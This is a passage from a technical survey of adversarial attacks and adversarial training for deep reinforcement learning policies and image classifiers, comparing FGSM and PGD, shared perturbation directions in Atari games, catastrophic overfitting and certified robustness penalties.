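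Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether sensitive directions are similar across states. Korkmaz computed a perturbation at one randomly chosen frame and added it to every frame of another episode, or of a different game. The directions came from an elastic-net attack, which looks for a small, sparse change that switches the action. All perturbations had the same Euclidean length, short enough that random noise of that length did little harm. The table gives the damage, averaged over ten episodes, on a scale where 0 means the normal score and 1 means the score from always taking the worst action.

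| Game | New direction for every frame | One direction, same game | One direction, other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A single reused direction did far more damage than noise in every game, and in five of the six games it did at least as much as a new direction for every frame. But the damage depends heavily on the attack used to find the direction. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change without favouring sparse ones, a reused direction did almost no damage in JamesBond (0.02), and directions from another game did almost none in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot (0.02 to 0.04).

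These findings concern how similar the loss's slope is across states, while the FGSM–PGD gap concerns how close to linear the loss is around one state. A policy's loss could slope in the same direction at every frame and still curve sharply within the perturbation budget, so the shared directions are compatible with the poor linear fit that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found, and neither result can be inferred from the other.

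A later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), uses gradients directly. It finds the direction along which the squared gradients are largest on average over ten episodes, then tests the direction from a second, independent run on the first run's frames. A score of 1 means it does as well as the first run's own direction. The scores were 0.99 for Freeway, 0.84 for BankHeist, 0.77 for RoadRunner and 0.49 for Pong. When the second run was under a Carlini–Wagner attack, the score fell to 0.28 for BankHeist and 0.04 for Pong.

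The main sensitive direction thus depends on which states the policy visits, more in some games than in others. The score doesn't measure how much of the total gradient lies along this direction, so it could be 0.99 even if most of the sensitivity at each frame lay in other directions.

### Harmful changes that no gradient found

Policies can also fail under changes that involve no search. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the frames of five Atari games by changing brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting, changing the perspective or adding compression artefacts. Over ten runs, these changes did about as much damage as a Carlini–Wagner attack or more, except for compression artefacts in Riverraid. On the same kind of damage scale, shifting the image by one or two pixels scored 0.87 in JamesBond, compared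 with 0.45 for Carlini–Wagner, and 0.62 in TimePilot, compared with 0.57. Rotating the image by 1.4 to 5 degrees changed its appearance less than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation did in all five games, according to a measure designed to match human perception.

Korkmaz concludes that sensitive directions are abundant in the policy landscape. This may be right, but most of the evidence comes from pixel changes much larger than FGSM and PGD usually allow. Shifting an image by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of an object by the object's full contrast. The brightness change for BankHeist multiplied each pixel value by 1.2 and added 40, so on a scale of 0 to 255 every pixel that did not hit the upper limit rose by at least 40 levels. A policy's loss could be linear when each pixel changes by at most one level, and the policy could still fail under all six image changes.

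### Does the path of an attack predict robustness?

PGD computes a loss and a gradient at every step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether the shape of the resulting path indicates robustness, using three small image classifiers. One was trained on ordinary images of clothing, and the other two were also trained on PGD perturbations, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. For each model, Durgule recorded 20 PGD steps of size ε/4 from a random start on 3,000 correctly classified images, and separately measured accuracy under attack with three restarts.

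| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Along the paths, the ordinary classifier's loss rose much faster than that of the two attack-trained classifiers, whose average final losses differed by only 0.05 (0.39 and 0.44). Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point difference in their accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness.

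That comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two classifiers were almost equally robust, so one would expect similar curves. The experiment does show that one can't predict robustness at a larger budget from the path at one budget, which fits how the PGD advantage changes with ε.

The gradient result is more convincing. The cosine between successive gradients early in the attack averaged 0.76 for the classifier trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the latter was at least as robust at both budgets. Robustness therefore can't be inferred from how steady the gradients are. A linear loss can be steep and so easy to attack, while a nonlinear loss can be so shallow that no allowed perturbation does any harm.

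Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the classifiers best. This number partly measures the outcome itself, since a classifier that gives no wrong answer in all 20 steps has classified the image correctly under attack. For a policy, the equivalent would be the first step at which the preferred action changes, but the action can change without reducing the return.

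### From one state to a whole episode

The three measures describe the surrogate loss only at the states where the evaluator computes them. An attack can take the policy to states it never otherwise visits, where the loss may have a different shape. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that perturbations also compound along a trajectory, unlike in supervised learning.

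Suppose each successful perturbation changes the lander's sideways velocity by 0.01 units per second. After 100 perturbations in the same direction, the velocity has changed by 1 unit per second. If the directions are random, the typical change is only 0.1. So two attacks could raise the surrogate loss equally at every state, yet one could change the lander's velocity ten times as much as the other.

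Korkmaz found a similar result in JamesBond. Perturbations computed separately for each frame pushed the policy towards many different actions and did little damage. The single direction reused across frames did more damage because it kept pushing the policy towards one action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Measurements at a single frame could not reveal this difference, which depends on the sequence of actions across frames.

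The gap also reveals nothing about the loss as a function of the network's weights, which researchers call a loss landscape too. Training adjusts the weights to suit all the states it visits. The usual conditions for a good solution therefore constrain curvature over the weights and not over the observation, as Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen point out.

In a ReLU network, the loss's curvature with respect to the observations and its curvature with respect to the weights can vary independently. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so FGSM and PGD would find the same perturbations and losses. But the curvature with respect to the unit's outgoing weights would be 100 times as large, and the curvature with respect to its incoming weights would be 1/100 as large.

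## What changes when a policy is trained against one-step or multi-step attacks?

A common defence is adversarial training, which attacks a network while it learns. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the goal for an image classifier as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ for a training image and $y_i$ for its correct label. The inner attack holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss at the perturbation the attack found, even if that perturbation doesn't maximize the loss.

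Some researchers train policies by feeding perturbed observations into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Others add a penalty for how much a perturbation can change the policy's output.

### What the inner attack costs

Ordinary training takes one backward pass per update to compute the gradient for the weights. Training against FGSM adds one more backward pass, and training against K-step PGD adds K. Wong and colleagues timed three methods on CIFAR-10, using one graphics card.

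| Inner attack | Backward passes per update | Seconds per pass through the data | Minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" training | 1 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM | 2 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

Every row takes about 13 seconds per backward pass. "Free" training uses the same backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, but it needed 80 passes through the data, while FGSM needed 15 and PGD 10.

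The difference in training time can be smaller in reinforcement learning, where the simulator often takes most of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that, for this reason, ten inner steps did not make training ten times as long. In their voltage-control experiment, Chung and Zhang attacked with probability 0.5 and only after the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes. From then on, their 20-step PGD averaged about 11 backward passes per update, and FGSM averaged 1.5.

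### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training sometimes collapses suddenly, leaving a network that resists FGSM very well but has no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It can happen because the update lowers the loss only at the point FGSM returns. Training can do this by flattening the loss over the whole box, which would make the network robust, or by bending the loss until the gradient at the clean input leads to a harmless corner, even if other corners become more harmful.

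The earlier two-coordinate loss can illustrate this if training is free to change the strength of its bend, $c$:

$$L(\delta)=2\delta_1+\delta_2-c\,\delta_1\delta_2,\qquad \epsilon=0.2.$$

The gradient at the clean input is (2, 1) for every value of $c$, so FGSM always returns (0.2, 0.2).

| Bend $c$ | Loss at FGSM's point | Highest loss in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
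| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Until $c$ reaches 5, training against FGSM also lowers the worst loss, so the network becomes more robust. Beyond 5, the loss at the corner FGSM chooses keeps falling while the loss at (0.2, −0.2) rises. With an inner attack that found the true maximum, $c$ would stop growing at 5, but with FGSM it keeps growing.

Real networks collapse quickly. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a classifier of small photographs with FGSM at ε = 8/255, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around the 23rd pass through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. This was the classifier whose gradient alignment fell from about 0.95 to 0.05.

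*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed the same kind of collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero.

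Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimizing the training loss therefore does very little to move the collapsed weights back toward the average.

A weak attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, the network kept 86% accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD broke it. Pan calls this gradient masking. The small number of steps may have contributed, since three steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255.

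### Random starts, shorter steps and aligned gradients

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work if each attack started at a random point in the box of allowed perturbations. They tested every network below with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts at ε = 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0% |
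| FGSM from the clean image, training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

They suggested that the random start helps by producing perturbations throughout the box, not just at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD perturbations moved to the corners. The network kept 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training, so perturbations inside the box are not necessary.

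Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of pixels end at an edge of the budget, and the rest end somewhere between 0.25ε and ε from their clean value. The root-mean-square change per pixel is then

$$\epsilon\sqrt{0.625+0.375\times0.4375}\approx0.89\,\epsilon ,$$

or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The straight-line approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. A step of 2ε takes every pixel to an edge from any starting point, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's, and training collapsed.

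If length is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should work as well as a random start. With early stopping, FGSM steps of 7/255 from the clean image gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Full steps of 8/255 gave 36.4%.

Random starts only postpone the problem. They raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty to the training loss, which they call GradAlign:

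$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big),$$

where η is a random point in the box and λ sets the weight of the penalty. By keeping gradient alignment high, the penalty keeps FGSM's step effective. In their tests, this prevented the collapse at larger budgets and brought robustness close to that of ten-step PGD training. The penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, so its updates take more computation than plain FGSM's.

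Researchers have since proposed many other fixes, such as adding more noise, choosing a step size for each image or starting from perturbations found earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) presents a later method, also called SORA, as a new form of fast adversarial training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

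Pan tries to remedy this by replacing the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on a separate set of images. The training method Pan designed to use this replacement collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without it and in none with it. The replacement fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts along with the weights.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns a special response to a trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. The special response and the lost features could both be results of the bending rather than other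 causes of the collapse.

### Does the same thing happen to control policies?

A search for tests of catastrophic overfitting in control policies found only studies of images, so whether it occurs in control policies is an open question. The closest evidence comes from Chung and Zhang, who trained one voltage-control agent against FGSM and another against 20-step PGD, then attacked each agent with both methods.

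| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

The FGSM-trained agent did not collapse under PGD, which caused 95% fewer voltage violations than it did against the undefended agent and reduced the reward much less. Still, testing this agent with FGSM alone would have missed all 257 violations that PGD caused. The PGD-trained agent had no violations under either attack and did slightly better on every measure of reward, though Chung and Zhang give no spread for the rewards.

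This is weak evidence that control policies are safe from the collapse, because it covers only one budget and the agents' final weights. In image classifiers, the collapse depends on the budget and can begin at almost any point in training.

Chung and Zhang's training also differs from the nested problem above. Their loss uses the perturbed observation only as the *next* state, to help set the target for the current state's Q-value. The update doesn't directly correct the network's output at the perturbed observation, so training may be less likely to distort the loss around the point FGSM picks.

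A direct test would be to train policies against FGSM at several budgets, save the weights often, and compare the surrogate losses that FGSM and a long PGD attack reach at the same observations.

### A multi-step attack can still be a weak one to train against

Duan and colleagues trained their navigation agents for another five million steps against 50-step PGD, which had done less damage than FGSM to the original agents. The table gives the average reward before and after this training.

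| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps (used in training) | 24.64 → 24.75 | 41.39 → 39.86 | 8.45 → 9.29 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 22.96 → 22.35 | 40.89 → 39.46 | 6.97 → 9.00 |
| FGSM | 23.06 → 23.85 | 40.89 → 38.46 | 7.48 → 9.10 |
| PGD with KL divergence, 50 steps | 20.34 → 22.46 | 33.87 → 38.11 | 6.55 → 8.42 |

Training barely helped the agents against the attack it used, except on Button. On Circle, they earned less than before under three of the four attacks. The most consistent gains came against the KL attack, which the agents had not trained on. But on all three tasks, they still earned less under the KL attack than under the training attack.

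Duan and colleagues do not report the retrained agents' rewards without an attack, so the lower rewards on Circle could reflect worse driving in general. They also do not compare these agents with ones trained for five million more steps without attacks, so the extra training might account for some of the gains. The experiment includes no FGSM-trained agents, so it can't show whether 50 steps were worth the extra gradient computations. One likely reason for the small benefit is that the training attack used randomly sampled actions, which can make its steps cancel out.

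Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared one-step with multi-step training in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, but for a different purpose. A world model predicts how an action will change the state of the environment, and a planner can use the model's gradients to improve a sequence of actions. They perturbed the model's internal states and actions during training to make those gradients more useful. Their FGSM used a random start and a step of 1.25ε, as in the image work.

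| Inner attack | Backward passes | Maze: minutes per pass through the data | Maze: success | Wall: minutes per pass through the data | Wall: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 120 | 94% | 14 | 94% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 165 | 96% | 20 | 90% |
| PGD, three steps | 4 | 201 | 94% | 24 | 94% |

Extra attack steps during training brought no consistent benefit. If each figure covers 50 trials, as in the paper's main experiments, the differences amount to one trial in the maze and two in the wall task. But success here means reaching the goal without an attack, so two models trained in the different ways could plan equally well and still respond very differently to PGD.

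### Penalising changes in the policy's output

Zhang and colleagues kept the observations clean while the agent gathered experience, and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

$D$ measures how much the policy's output changes when it receives the false state $\hat s$ instead of $s$, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty follows from the paper's bound on how much such changes can reduce the policy's value.

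The form of $D$ depends on the algorithm. For PPO it is the KL divergence, and for DDPG it is the distance between the two actions. For DQN, the penalty grows as another action's Q-value approaches or overtakes the Q-value of the action preferred at the clean state.

Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly in the same experiments. A PPO walker that was attacked on half of its training steps scored −11 even when tested without an attack, while the ordinary walker scored about 4,620. The attack used the value network, and this kind of attack had harmed the trained walker no more than noise did, so the damage probably came from disrupting the learning. For this reason, Chung and Zhang let the agent learn the basic task before attacking it.

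Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to solve the inner maximization problem, the first of which takes gradient steps. For PPO and DDPG, this method also adds noise, as their MAD attack does. For PPO they used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε, a reach of exactly 1. If the search misses the maximum, the penalty is too small, and the policy could in principle learn to keep its output nearly unchanged at the points the search finds while still changing it more at others.

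The second way computes an upper limit on $D$ that holds for every point in the box. The simplest version tracks intervals through the network. For example, if a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a unit that doubles it must output a value between 1.8 and 2.2. The true maximum of $D$ can't exceed the upper limit, so training that lowers this limit can't hide a harmful perturbation by bending the loss.

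However, the limit can be much too high. If two units both copy the reading and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method based on convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit with a simpler region that contains all its possible outputs.

The next table gives the average reward under the most damaging attack tried. For DQN, the gradient search was ordinary PGD, and the attack was also ordinary PGD with ten steps at ε = 1/255.

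| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Penalty with gradient steps | Penalty with convex bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 734 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker, PPO | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| Walker, DDPG | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |
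| Pong, DQN | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0 | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist, DQN | 56 | 1,006 | 1,232 |

Training with gradient steps and training with convex bounds both helped on every task. Gradient steps did better for PPO, although returns varied so much between episodes that their lead on the walker task is uncertain. Neither version was consistently better for DDPG. On all the Atari games, convex bounds did at least as well as PGD. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with convex bounds scored 44,732 under attack, compared with 20,402 for the agent trained with PGD.

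Training an Atari agent took about 15 hours without the penalty, 40 with gradient steps and 50 with convex bounds. The bounds can also be used to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a given action. For agents trained with the bounds, this proof covered every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

For the PGD-trained agents, the same method could not prove a single action safe. The bounds may just be too loose for these networks, so the actions are not necessarily easy to change. But without a proof, the agents' scores depend on how strong the ten-step attack is. Zhang and colleagues say that such attacks typically use a step size of ε/K, which gives a reach of only 1, so a better search might lower the scores further.
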